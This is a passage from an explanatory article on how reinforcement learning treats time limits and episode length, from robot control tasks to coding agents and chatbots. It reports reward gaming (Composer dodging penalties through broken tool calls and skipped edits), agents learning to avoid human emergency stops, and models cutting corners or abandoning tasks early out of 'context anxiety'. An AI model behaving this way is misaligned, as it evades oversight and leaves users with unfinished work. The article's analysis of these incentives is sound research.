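Composer's incentive never reversed, which Jackson and colleagues attribute to a quirk in the reward function. If left alone, it would have made Composer edit far less. They don't explain the quirk, but a good edit may have earned no more than a question, in which case editing could only lose reward.

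Cursor could penalise every broken call because broken calls are never useful. That wouldn't work for questions, since Cursor wants Composer to ask them when a request is ambiguous. A penalty on every question would encourage the model to guess what the user wants and edit too eagerly. Cursor's technical report on Composer 2 describes separate tests for ambiguous requests and for questions that the model should answer without editing any code.

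Some measures of success can also hide this behaviour. For example, Cursor reports a 2.28 percent increase in edits that persist in the user's code for an improved version of Composer. If such a measure counts only the edits that a model makes, the model can raise it by skipping risky edits.

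## How do training algorithms treat time limits, and what if the clock is hidden?

Cursor's training algorithm learned nothing from discarded attempts. When a time limit cuts an attempt short, a training algorithm keeps the attempt but has to assign a value to what would have happened next. It can set that value to zero or estimate it, and the choice affects how the agent behaves as the limit approaches.

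Pardo and colleagues argue that the right way to treat a time limit depends on whether it is part of the task or exists only for training. For example, a designer who wants a robot to walk indefinitely may still restart it every few hundred steps so that it practises in many situations.

### The update target for each kind of limit

Many algorithms learn the value of a state by moving their current estimate towards a *target*, a slightly better estimate based on what happened next. The target is normally the reward r that the agent just received plus the discounted value V of the next state s′:

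target = r + γV(s′)

*Bootstrapping* means using an estimated value in place of rewards not yet observed. When a task really ends, no reward can follow, so the target is the final reward, r.

If the limit is part of the task, running out of time is a real ending, and the target is r. At every other step, the value of the next state depends on the time left as well as on the situation. If the limit exists only for training, the algorithm should bootstrap at the cut as it does at any other step. With n steps left before the agent acts, the targets are:

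| What happens | Limit is part of the task | Limit is only for training |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes or fails | r | r |
| Time runs out | r | r + γV(s′) |
| The episode continues | r + γV(s′, n − 1) | r + γV(s′) |

Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step and could keep walking forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, walking forever is worth 100 points. On the last step before the time limit, the value target is 1 if the limit is part of the task and 100 if the limit is only for training.

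Pardo and colleagues describe the common mistake of using r as the target when time runs out but not telling the agent how much time is left. The target for the same robot pose is then sometimes 1 and sometimes close to 100, and the algorithm learns a value in between.

### Why a hidden timer makes identical states differ in value

A *hidden timer* ends the episode at a time limit the agent can't observe. Two moments can then look the same to the agent even though one has far more reward ahead of it. Researchers call this *state aliasing*.

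Pardo and colleagues illustrate it with the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every further step there costs 1 point. Suppose the episode lasts five steps. An agent that jumps at step j gains 1 point and then pays for the remaining 5 − j steps, so its return without discounting is

1 − (5 − j) = j − 4

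| Jump at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The best plan is to wait for four steps and jump on the fifth. An agent that sees the remaining time can learn this, but one that sees only "state A" has to follow the same rule at every step. If it always jumps, it gets −3. If it jumps with 1 percent probability at each step, it gets about −0.05 on average. Any chance of jumping makes its expected return negative, so it does best by staying in A and getting nothing.

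If an agent can't see the timer, the end of an episode looks random to it, and how likely the episode seems to end in a given state depends on the agent's own behaviour. For example, an agent that spends a whole episode of T steps in one state sees the episode end there once in T steps, while an agent that always leaves that state immediately never sees the episode end there.

A hidden timer can also mislead an agent when the best policy doesn't require a clock. In the Two-Goal Gridworld, reaching one corner earns 50 points and reaching the opposite corner earns 20. The agent loses 1 point for each move and loses nothing for staying put. It starts in a random cell, and the episode ends when it reaches a goal or after three steps. If both goals are more than three moves away, the agent should stay where it is.

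The researchers trained agents with Q-learning, which bootstraps. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49. In a cell two moves away, the algorithm counts the neighbouring cell's value in two updates out of three, and counts zero in the other because time has run out. The estimate is therefore

−1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × 49 ≈ 31

By the same rule, a cell three moves away is worth about 20 and a cell four moves away about 12, although no agent can reach the goal from there in time. The agent with the hidden timer always headed for the closest goal, even when it was out of reach. The agent that was given the remaining time stayed put in those cases. Methods that use complete returns instead of bootstrapping avoid this error, but they can't solve the Last Moment problem without a clock.

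Discounting makes a hidden timer less harmful. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step for 1,000 steps. Without discounting, its remaining return falls steadily from 1,000 to 1, and an agent that can't see the time can only learn the average of about 500. At γ = 0.99, the remaining return stays above 90 until about 230 steps are left, so a single estimate is nearly right for most of the episode.

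Pardo and colleagues found a similar pattern on 19 simulated control tasks with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. At γ = 0.99, agents without a clock often kept up with those that had one at first, then stopped improving, because better agents reach the time limit more often. At γ = 1, they often failed badly in training. Agents without a clock can still do reasonably well if they rarely reach the limit, or if something they observe changes with time, such as the distance they have covered.

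### What agents do when they can see the clock

Whenever the time limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues recommend *time-awareness*, which means including the remaining time in the agent's input. The agent can then take different risks depending on how much time is left.

In their Queue of Cars problem, the agent drives a car in slow traffic, nine places from its exit. If it stays in the queue, it moves up one place with probability 50 percent. If it tries to overtake, it moves up with probability 80 percent but has a 10 percent chance of a collision, which ends the episode. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise.

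Suppose the car is one place from the exit and that it simply stays put in the remaining 10 percent of overtaking attempts. With one step left, the agent should overtake, since that succeeds 80 percent of the time and waiting only 50 percent. With two steps left, it does slightly better to wait first and overtake only if necessary:

- wait, then overtake: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90
- overtake at once, and again if needed: 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88

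An agent without a clock can't tell the two cases apart, because the car is in the same place in both. The time-aware PPO agent learned to adapt optimally to its position and the time left. Without the clock, PPO learned various worse strategies, depending on the random numbers at the start of training.

In Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, the agent without a clock or discounting stayed in place to collect its survival bonus. The time-aware agent, given a limit of 300 steps, hopped forward efficiently and then threw itself forward just before time ran out, which Pardo and colleagues compare to a photo finish. The jump added distance, and the agent lost no reward from the fall that would have followed because the episode was over. This behaviour works well in a 300-step race but is useless in a robot that has to keep moving.

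### Partial-episode bootstrapping

For tasks without a natural limit, Pardo and colleagues propose *partial-episode bootstrapping*. The designer still restarts the agent after a fixed number of steps, but the algorithm adds the estimated value of the last state, as in the right-hand column of the table of targets.

In the Two-Goal Gridworld, this made the agent always head for the 50-point goal, which is the best policy without a time limit, even though its training episodes still lasted only three steps.

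In Hopper, an agent trained this way on short episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. That is more than 3,000 times the length of its training episodes, which the paper gives as 200 steps in one place and 300 in another. The agent could learn this because a pose at the end of one episode resembles poses in the middle of others, and the training data include what follows those. Standard PPO did significantly worse, whether trained on episodes of 300 steps or 1,000.

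Another experiment used a task with no ending, in which a ball pushes a cube to a target and a new target then appears. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent with partial-episode bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard agent.

Bootstrapping at the time limit also helps algorithms that store and reuse past experience. In a gridworld with a penalty of 1 per step, Q-learning got much worse as its store of experience grew. Bootstrapping at the 200-step limit almost removed this effect. Pardo and colleagues explain that an agent runs out of time in different places as its behaviour changes, so old records of timeouts become misleading.

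This works only if the algorithm's estimates of state values are reliable. If short episodes from a fixed starting point never reach some states, the algorithm can only guess their value. The researchers therefore recommend starting episodes from varied states.

### Counting rewards after the end

Bootstrapping at the cut changes the objective, because the agent's estimated return then includes rewards from after the nominal end of the episode. The robot in the earlier example earns 1 point per step at γ = 0.99, with episodes of 300 steps.

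| Steps left before the cut | Value from within the episode | Value from after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95.1 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 60.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 99 |

Near the end of the episode, the robot is guided almost entirely by rewards that would come after the cutoff at step 300, so it has a reason to land safely at that step instead of lunging forward.

In the Last Moment problem, the same change reverses what the agent learns. At γ = 0.99, staying in state B forever has a value of −100. If the algorithm bootstraps when time runs out, the target for jumping on the fifth step is 1 − 99 = −98, although the agent receives a reward of +1 and no penalty. An agent trained this way should never jump, with or without a clock.

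The incentivized episode, Carlsmith's term for the span of consequences that affect the updates, may therefore differ from the episode the designer names. Strictly speaking, no update depends on what happens to this robot after step 300, because the simulator restarts it. But the updates use what happened after similar states in other episodes to estimate what would have followed, so training favours policies that would do well if the episode continued.

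If a limit exists only for training, the designer can also choose its length. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counted how often an untrained policy reached the goal within 20,000 steps under different time limits. The count varied greatly with the limit, and agents that reached the goal more often before training performed better after it. The paper recommends treating the limit as an adjustable setting of the learning system, not as part of the problem.

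### How software reports the two endings

The right target depends on why an episode ended, so an algorithm needs that information. The Gymnasium toolkit reports termination and truncation separately. It applies a step limit to its environments by default and reports episodes cut off at that limit as truncated.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that must complete a set number of laps as fast as possible. If the finish counts as termination, the agent should optimize for exactly that many laps, and it doesn't matter if the car would crash just past the line. If the finish counts as truncation, the agent learns to drive as if the race continued, which makes it slower but safer on the last lap.

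The code for the two versions differs by one word. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives this as the incorrect target, where "done" is 1 after any ending and 0 otherwise:

target = r + γ × (1 − done) × V(s′)

The correct version replaces "done" with "terminated", which stays 0 when an episode is only truncated. Before version 0.26, a program had to check an extra field for truncation. According to the tutorial, if the limit is part of the task, the agent's observation must also include the remaining time.

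Separate signals aren't enough if the program loses the last state. Training programs often run many copies of an environment and restart each one automatically, so the observation they return after an episode ends may already belong to the next one. An algorithm that bootstraps from that observation would give a robot that was about to fall the value of one starting upright. *Jaxnasium* (2026) describes a newer library that avoids this by storing the final observation separately.

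Researchers were still correcting such errors in 2026. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) examined why soft actor-critic had lagged behind PPO at training simulated legged robots in thousands of parallel environments, and identified incorrect handling of timeouts as one of three causes. Their version stores the state just before the restart and recalculates its value each time the algorithm reuses the data, because a saved estimate would go out of date. Soft actor-critic then matched PPO on the robots they tested, but they made several other changes at the same time, so we can't tell from this result how much the timeout correction contributed.

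Bootstrapping at time limits, but not at true endings, is no longer controversial. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as standard practice.

### When a person stops the agent

The same distinction affects how an agent responds to a person who can stop it. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, an agent playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, learned to avoid emergency stops even without a penalty for them. Training started from a policy that could already do part of the task and encouraged the agent to stay close to it, so without a penalty the agent should have kept that policy.

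The targets show why counting stops as truncations solved the problem. Let e be 1 if the person stops the agent and 0 otherwise. At a stop, the two treatments give:

- termination: −e
- truncation: −e + γV(s′)

Suppose the next state is worth 50 and γ = 0.99. With truncation, a penalty of 1 lowers the target from 49.5 to 48.5, exactly the reduction the designer intended. With termination, the target is −1, and removing the penalty only raises it to 0, so the agent still loses nearly 50 points by being stopped. If the next state were worth −50, termination would instead make being stopped attractive, just as negative rewards encouraged Kobayashi's robot to fail.

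Truncation removes this unintended incentive, but stops can still distort learning. In one version of Lunar Lander, the supervisor intervened only when the craft descended too fast near the ground. Agents trained only to avoid interventions, with no preference for the original policy, stayed away from the ground, so they never landed.

Mistaken stops also hide what would have happened next. In another test, the researchers added random stops often enough to interrupt 99 percent of normal-length attempts at least once. Their method's success rate fell from 0.99 to 0.61, even though it treated stops as truncations. With stops that would interrupt 90 percent of attempts, the success rate was still 0.91.

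A designer may also want the agent to avoid being stopped. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, consider an observer such as a passenger in a self-driving car, who becomes less comfortable with each bad manoeuvre and eventually takes over. Each action adds a hidden cost. If the costs so far add up to C, the probability of a stop at that step is

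1 / (1 + e^−(C − b))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and b sets the observer's patience. With b = 4, the probability is about 2 percent when C is 0, 50 percent when C is 4, and 88 percent when C is 6. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent receives nothing more once it is stopped, so the agent has a reason to learn what bothers the observer.

The hidden total of costs is like a hidden timer that runs faster when the agent behaves badly, and the solution is similar to time-awareness. The algorithm estimates the costs from when the agent is and isn't stopped, then adds their estimated total to the agent's input. In driving and simplified Atari games, this worked significantly better than directly penalizing the agent for being stopped.

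### Can agents keep time by themselves?

An agent may be able to infer how much time remains even if its input doesn't include a timer. If every episode has the same limit, an agent that can count its steps can infer how many are left.

*Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019) tested agents' ability to time intervals with a task from animal research. Two signals flash on a screen, between 10 and 100 frames apart. The agent must then wait the same length of time before moving its gaze to a target.

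One agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, reproduced the intervals almost perfectly, including lengths it had not seen in training. The network had in effect learned a counter whose activity rose between the two flashes and then fell, returning to its starting level when the same interval had passed again.

An agent without memory also learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. After the first flash, it moved its gaze along a fixed path, so where it was looking showed how much time had passed. At the second flash, it switched to another path that brought its gaze to the target at about the right time. Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy", meaning that the agent uses its own effects on its surroundings as a memory. Movements that look pointless can therefore serve as a clock. This method wouldn't work in the Last Moment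 problem, where waiting changes nothing the agent can see.

Later studies found other kinds of internal clock. Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, rewarded a recurrent agent for marking every fourth frame of a video. Its network activity came to repeat every four frames. The agent kept time even when the video was blank, so it didn't depend on visual cues. Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, found some units in recurrent agents that became active at particular moments and others whose activity steadily rose or fell.

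An agent that can keep time may not do so if it has an easier option. In *Chronocooked*, by Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026), an agent puts an onion in an oven with an invisible timer and earns a reward for delivering the soup. Recurrent agents with enough memory usually waited before checking the oven continuously, and they waited longer when the timer was longer. A non-recurrent agent started checking almost at once and continued until the soup was ready. Checking carried no penalty, so this policy was just as good. When the researchers reduced the reward for removing the soup too early or too late, the non-recurrent agent could also time an interval, but only one of its runs succeeded when the timing had to be exact.

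The tasks in these studies were designed to involve timing, but *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) finds that an ordinary time limit can have the same effect. Its agents had up to 32 steps to complete a task in a small gridworld, and the reward for success fell from nearly 1 at the start to 0.1 at the end. A linear formula could recover the current step from a recurrent agent's memory. Even before training, the formula accounted for 52 percent of the variation in step number, because the network's state drifts as it receives inputs.

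The researchers then gave a clock to an agent whose memory they erased at every step. It learned the task in a median of 120,000 interactions, compared with 175,000 for the agent with memory but no clock. On this task, memory was useful mainly because it let the agent track the time. Removing the clock from an agent's input may therefore not hide the timer if the agent still has its memory.

Agents can also rely on time when they shouldn't. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) studies robots that learn repeated movements from human demonstrations. People moved at a steady pace, so elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions 89 percent of the time in one task and 80 percent in another, about twice as often as always guessing the most common number. The demonstrations contained almost no pauses, so nothing in training discouraged the robots from treating elapsed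 time as progress. The paper argues that they therefore count idle time as progress too. The growing length of a transcript might give a language model a similar clue.

To stop an agent from predicting the end of an episode by counting steps, a designer has to give the episode the same chance of ending at every step. If the limit in the Last Moment problem is always five steps, an agent that can count will jump on the fifth. If the designer draws the limit at random from one to five, an agent that reaches the fifth step still knows that it is the last. With a 20 percent chance of ending at every step, episodes average five steps, the same as with the fixed limit, but a jump at any time leads to four more steps in state B on average. The expected return from jumping is always 1 − 4 = −3, so even an agent with a perfect clock should stay in A.

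## Do language-model agents respond to the length of their episodes?

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up for training language models on maths questions. The state is the question plus the response so far, and each action adds a token to the response. The episode ends when the model produces a stop token or uses up its token budget, so the model usually decides when to stop.

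Agents that repair software or search for information need longer episodes. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), an episode is a whole task made up of turns. On each turn, the model writes an action, such as a block of code, and reads the result. The episode ends when the model signals that it has finished or reaches the turn limit. A test of the final state then gives a single reward of 0 or 1.

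If an episode is scored once at the end, without discounting, a correct answer earns the same reward after 10,000 tokens as after 100. The reward therefore gives the model no incentive to prolong or shorten an episode, except to finish before the length limit. Length still affects training, partly through the formula that turns rewards into model updates.

### How dividing by length favours long wrong answers

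Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training language models, uses the average reward for a group of answers to the same question as its baseline. The score that drives the update is the *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The algorithm divides this advantage by the number of tokens in the response and applies the result to each token. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 therefore contributes −0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only −0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long.

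Suppose the first token commits the model to either a short attempt or a long one, and both are wrong. GRPO penalises the short opening ten times as strongly, so on average the model shifts towards the long one. If both attempts are right, the model shifts towards the short one. Without the division by length, both openings would get the same score and the model would not shift towards either.

Models trained with GRPO tend to write longer wrong answers entirely because of the update rule, since every wrong answer earns 0, whatever its length. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the boat scored more points by continuing to circle.

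Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this by training a small model on maths questions with GRPO and with a corrected version that doesn't divide by response length or standard deviation. Responses grew longer as the reward rose in both cases, but only the GRPO-trained model's responses kept growing after the reward had started to level off. The corrected version also led to much shorter wrong answers on test questions. The growth of responses during training, which people often take as a sign of developing reasoning, may therefore be partly an artefact. The researchers also checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula doesn't divide by response length, and found that all five did so anyway.

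Other researchers disagree about how much this bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it has little effect in GRPO, because right and wrong answers roughly balance, but that it is stronger in a related algorithm, GSPO. By the same reasoning, answers should get shorter when a model is usually right and longer when it is usually wrong. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the second half of this prediction. With a simpler training method, a model that learned from both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one that learned only from correct ones.

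*SWE-Master* (2026), which trains a model to fix bugs in real software, divides the training loss by a fixed constant instead of the length of each attempt, while *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, still averages the loss over the tokens in each attempt.

### What to do with a response that hits the limit

When a time limit cuts off a robot's episode, the training algorithm can add the estimated value of the last state to the reward. GRPO has no critic to supply that estimate, so developers must either score the unfinished response or leave it out of training.

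*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, compares several ways of treating responses that exceed the length limit. The system gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise, and by default it penalised any response over the limit. The researchers were concerned that this punished sound reasoning just for being long, so they tried *masking*, which leaves cut-off responses out of the update. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30 to 36.

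They then introduced a gradual penalty. It starts at 16,384 tokens and grows evenly to 1 point at the limit of 20,480.

| Response length in tokens | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | 0 | −2 |

Adding this penalty raised the score from 38 to 41. The team introduced its changes one after another, so these figures don't directly compare masking with the gradual penalty.

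The gradual penalty gives the model a reason to finish as it nears the limit. If the model answers at 16,384 tokens and is right with probability p, its expected reward is 2p − 1. If it continues to 20,480 tokens and is right with probability q, its expected reward is 2q − 2. Using all the remaining space increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points.

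Masking creates a different incentive because a masked response brings no penalty. A model that is likely to fail could avoid punishment by writing until it runs out of space, much as Composer avoided it with broken tool calls. *SWE-Master* reports that DeepSWE, an earlier software-engineering project, found training more stable when it masked cut-off attempts. But when the *SWE-Master* researchers tried masking, the reward fell steadily and training collapsed. They think the results differed because their model had already trained extensively on long, varied examples and faced harder tasks. The lack of any penalty for running out of time could also have contributed.

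### Turn limits in agent training

Early in the training of *SWE-Master*, about 20 percent of attempts ran out of tokens or turns. The agent would write tests, revise them and write more without ever submitting its work. The researchers checked the code from these attempts and found that about 24 percent had already fixed the bug. Those attempts had earned no reward because the agent had not submitted the fix.

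The researchers made two changes. When an attempt ran out of time, the system submitted whatever the agent had written, and a correct fix earned half the normal reward. The system also showed the agent, after every turn, how many turns remained. Training became stable, and the share of test problems solved rose from 57.8 percent before reinforcement learning to 61.4 percent after it.

The trained agent also used far more of its 150-turn limit. Its attempts most often lasted between 120 and 140 turns, whereas the model before reinforcement learning tended to submit earlier. This fits the reward, because a fix earns the same on turn 20 as on turn 149, so the agent loses nothing by running more checks if it submits before the limit. Continuing until the limit forces a submission increases the expected reward only if the extra work more than doubles the chance of a correct fix.

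The researchers interpret the longer attempts as more active debugging, because the agent ran commands and edited files more often. Some of this work was useful, since the agent solved many more problems when the limit was raised from 25 turns to 150. But the gains began to level off beyond 125 turns, roughly when the agent now finished, so some of the extra work may only have filled the available time.

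Developers differ in how they treat attempts that reach a limit. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains one model on several kinds of task, excludes attempts that fail because a server breaks down but keeps those that run out of time, turns or space. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives no reward without an explicit submission. *SynPlanResearch-R1* treats attempts that exceed the token or turn limit as void.

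| Training system | Treatment of an attempt that runs out of turns |
|---|---|
| *Arctic-SWE* | Reward of 0, kept in training |
| *SWE-Master* | Half the normal reward for the work so far |
| *Maco-RL*, some tasks | Reward of 0, kept in training |
| *Maco-RL*, other tasks | 80 percent of the normal reward for the work so far |
| *SynPlanResearch-R1* | Left out of the update, counted in the group average |

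Partial credit makes running out of time less costly, so the agent has less reason to submit early.

### Penalties that make quitting cheap

Some developers reduce an agent's reward for longer attempts, to save computation. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that an agent then loses little by failing early. Suppose an agent has 100 turns, a solved task earns 1 point, and the penalty grows in proportion to the turns used, reaching half a point at 100. An agent that stops after two turns without solving the task scores −0.01. An agent that works for all 100 turns with a 30 percent chance of success scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 on average, so it would do better by stopping after two.

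To remove this incentive, *Arctic-SWE* gives −1 to malformed tool calls and to responses that break off midway, while an honest attempt that runs out of turns gets 0. The rule is a precaution rather than a response to observed quitting. The main training run had no length penalty, and the researchers say the rule had almost no effect there. The rule also would not catch every way of quitting, since an agent could submit a useless fix in the correct format on its second turn and lose only 0.01.

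*Long-MDR* avoids part of the problem by applying its penalties for hitting the limit, idling and looping only to unsuccessful attempts. An agent that finds the right answer can take as long as it needs, though it still loses reward for repeating searches.

Longer attempts can be a disadvantage under a tighter time limit. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can train other agents. On a set of development tasks with a 600-second limit, the untrained model never ran out of time, while most versions trained with reinforcement learning ran out between 4 and 22 times. The paper describes longer episodes as a side effect of the training.

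Long outputs can also result from faulty training rather than from a model wanting a longer episode. In one *Singularity-Bench* entry, the trained model often kept reasoning until it reached the output limit without taking an action. This happened at least once in 74 of 100 test attempts, compared with 24 for the untrained model. The number of tasks solved was 9, down from 33 before training. The agent in charge had trained the model on only 72 attempts and had counted 26 cancelled ones as failures.

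Some tests now tell the agent its turn limit. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), the instructions give the maximum number of turns, say that whatever the agent has produced by then will be graded, and tell it to plan for this. An agent that wraps up near the limit is following these instructions, but it is harder to explain why an agent would wrap up with many turns left.

### Context anxiety in Claude Sonnet 4.5

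A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. A long task can fill the window with instructions, files and the results of earlier actions. Cognition had to redesign Devin, its software-engineering agent, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how the model behaved as its context window filled.

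As Claude Sonnet 4.5 approached the limit of its context window, it began to summarise its progress and became more decisive about finishing. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it seemed to believe it was nearly out of space, even when it had plenty left. Cognition calls this "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

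Cognition first tried to prevent the behaviour with a reminder at the start of the prompt. This wasn't enough, so the team added another at the end. They then found a more effective method: they used a version of the model with a one-million-token context window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens, after which the model behaved normally.

This is good evidence that the model was responding to the limit it believed it had, because the larger window changed how much room it seemed to have without giving it more room to use. However, the evidence is informal, and Cognition gives no figures for how often the model stopped early or how much the larger window helped.

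Anthropic confirms the behaviour in an engineering post about coding agents that work for hours. With Sonnet 4.5, the problem persisted despite *compaction*, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary so that the agent can continue. The author had to use full resets, where a new agent starts with an empty context window and a written handover from the previous one.

If the model were responding only to the amount of space left, compaction should have helped more, since it also frees up space. The author's explanation is that compaction doesn't give the agent a clean slate. The model may still be able to tell from the summary that it has been working for a long time, but the post doesn't test this.

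### Giving up on the Tower of Hanoi

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured a similar behaviour in six models. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 disks need 4,095. The researchers report that every puzzle fitted well within the models' output limits.

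A panel of other language models checked each response for statements that the task was too long or exceeded the model's capacity. The table gives the share of each model's failures in which it gave up citing such a reason.

| Model | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

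Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that made the term well known, has one of the lowest rates. A single long puzzle may not trigger the behavior Cognition saw in long coding sessions, or the model may cut corners near a limit without saying why. The researchers acknowledge their method misses disengagement that a model doesn't put into words.

They also asked each model afterwards how many tokens it thought its solution had required. Models overestimated by about 24 percent when they had expressed worry about limits and underestimated by 19 percent when they hadn't. Among responses by the same model at the same difficulty, those that expressed worry were correct about 15 percentage points less often. When they were correct, they were 54 percent longer. These correlations don't establish that a wrong estimate caused a model to give up, especially since the models gave their estimates after the attempts.

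The researchers then trained a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, to imitate correct solutions that expressed no such worry. They trained it on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on odd numbers. With seven disks, the rate of worry fell from 63 to 34 percent, but the share of correct answers rose only from 3.3 to 6.7 percent. The model therefore seems to have been unable to solve most of these puzzles, whether or not it gave up. With five disks, the rate of worry fell from 28 to 12 percent and accuracy rose from 77 to 83 percent.

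### Later models

According to Anthropic's post, Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed that behavior", so the author dropped the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session. The post describes one developer's experience with one system and gives no measurements.

Newer models also misjudge how much context they have used, though not always in the same direction. *Context Language Models* (2026) gave three models prompts of different lengths and asked them to estimate the number of tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low, so it would overestimate the room it had left. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate. Stating the token count at points in the text improved the models' estimates, especially when the last count was close to the question.

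Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, tested four newer models on research questions and machine-learning tasks. They let each model decide when to replace parts of its history with a summary, showed it how much of its context window was in use, and warned it when the window was nearly full. With a window of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 usually responded to the first warning by giving its answer. GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro usually summarised their history and kept working.

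This differs slightly from the behaviour that Cognition described, because the window really was almost full. But Opus 5.5 could have made room by summarising, and it did so in only 4 percent of tasks, compared with 42 to 53 percent for the others. With small windows, it also scored lower than when the system summarised automatically, so answering early may have led it to get fewer answers right.

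Devoto and colleagues use "context anxiety" differently, to mean summarising long before it is necessary. Their standard instructions included a sentence telling the models to consider summarising only once the window was 85 percent full. Without that sentence, Kimi K3 typically made its first summary at 29 percent of a 128,000-token window, and Opus 5.5 at 16 percent. With large windows, Kimi and DeepSeek also scored about 8 points lower without the sentence than with automatic summaries, while GPT and Opus showed no comparable loss. Because one sentence in the prompt can change this behaviour so much, it is risky to treat the behaviour as a fixed trait of a model.

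### Possible causes in training

Nobody has established what in training causes context anxiety, but the turn and token limits used in training are an obvious candidate. Suppose an agent has a 60 percent chance of being right if it submits now and an 80 percent chance if it works longer, and a cut-off attempt earns nothing. If the risk of a cutoff is c, continuing is worth 0.8(1 − c), which beats submitting now only if c is below 25 percent. If a cut-off attempt instead earns half of what it would have earned if completed, the threshold is 50 percent. A model that learned this rule but underestimated its remaining space would finish too early.

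Sonnet 4.5 ran more tool calls in parallel early in a session and worked more cautiously near the limit of its context window. Cognition suspects from this behaviour that training taught the model to track how much context its actions use. Anthropic's post doesn't discuss the cause.

Penalties for length could have a similar effect. Devoto and colleagues note that Kimi K3's developers penalised overly long attempts in training. This may have taught the model to save tokens even when it had room, though they didn't test this. A model could also learn to wrap up early by imitating example texts, without any reward for finishing early. When Igbinedion and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on all correct solutions, including those that expressed worry about limits, its accuracy with five disks fell from 77 to 47 percent. When they left out the solutions that expressed worry, it rose to 83 percent.

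### Chatbots selected for longer conversations

The user usually decides when a casual conversation ends, and a company may prefer that it end later. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to make conversations longer on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters.

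Researchers trained a second model to predict whether a user would keep talking to a chatbot after a given reply. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages. For each message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted engagement. In tests with randomly assigned users, this made conversations up to 70 percent longer.

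A 30-day experiment compared three targets for the prediction. Users of this app can ask the chatbot to replace a reply they dislike. The figures are changes relative to a chatbot without such selection.

| Target | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a replacement | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

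Selecting only for continued conversation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in returning users. Conversation length was an imperfect measure of success even for a company that mainly wants people to come back.

The researchers used this reward only to select among the chatbot's replies, and for each choice they considered only the user's next message or two. They never updated the chatbot with the reward, so it did not learn to prolong conversations. They describe the method as a first step towards training the chatbot directly with PPO. A chatbot trained that way would in effect receive a survival bonus for every reply that kept the user talking, much like the bonus that led Hopper to stand still.

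## Can an agent be trained not to care how long its episode lasts?

A developer who needs to switch an agent off doesn't want it to have an incentive to stay on, although a chatbot company may want its conversations to last. Fixing the length of episodes removes the agent's influence over when they end, but this is rarely possible outside training. For agents that keep this influence, researchers have proposed training them to have no preference between episode lengths, making any action outside a closed room end the episode, or having them optimise a single step at a time.

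### Rewarding an agent for varying the length

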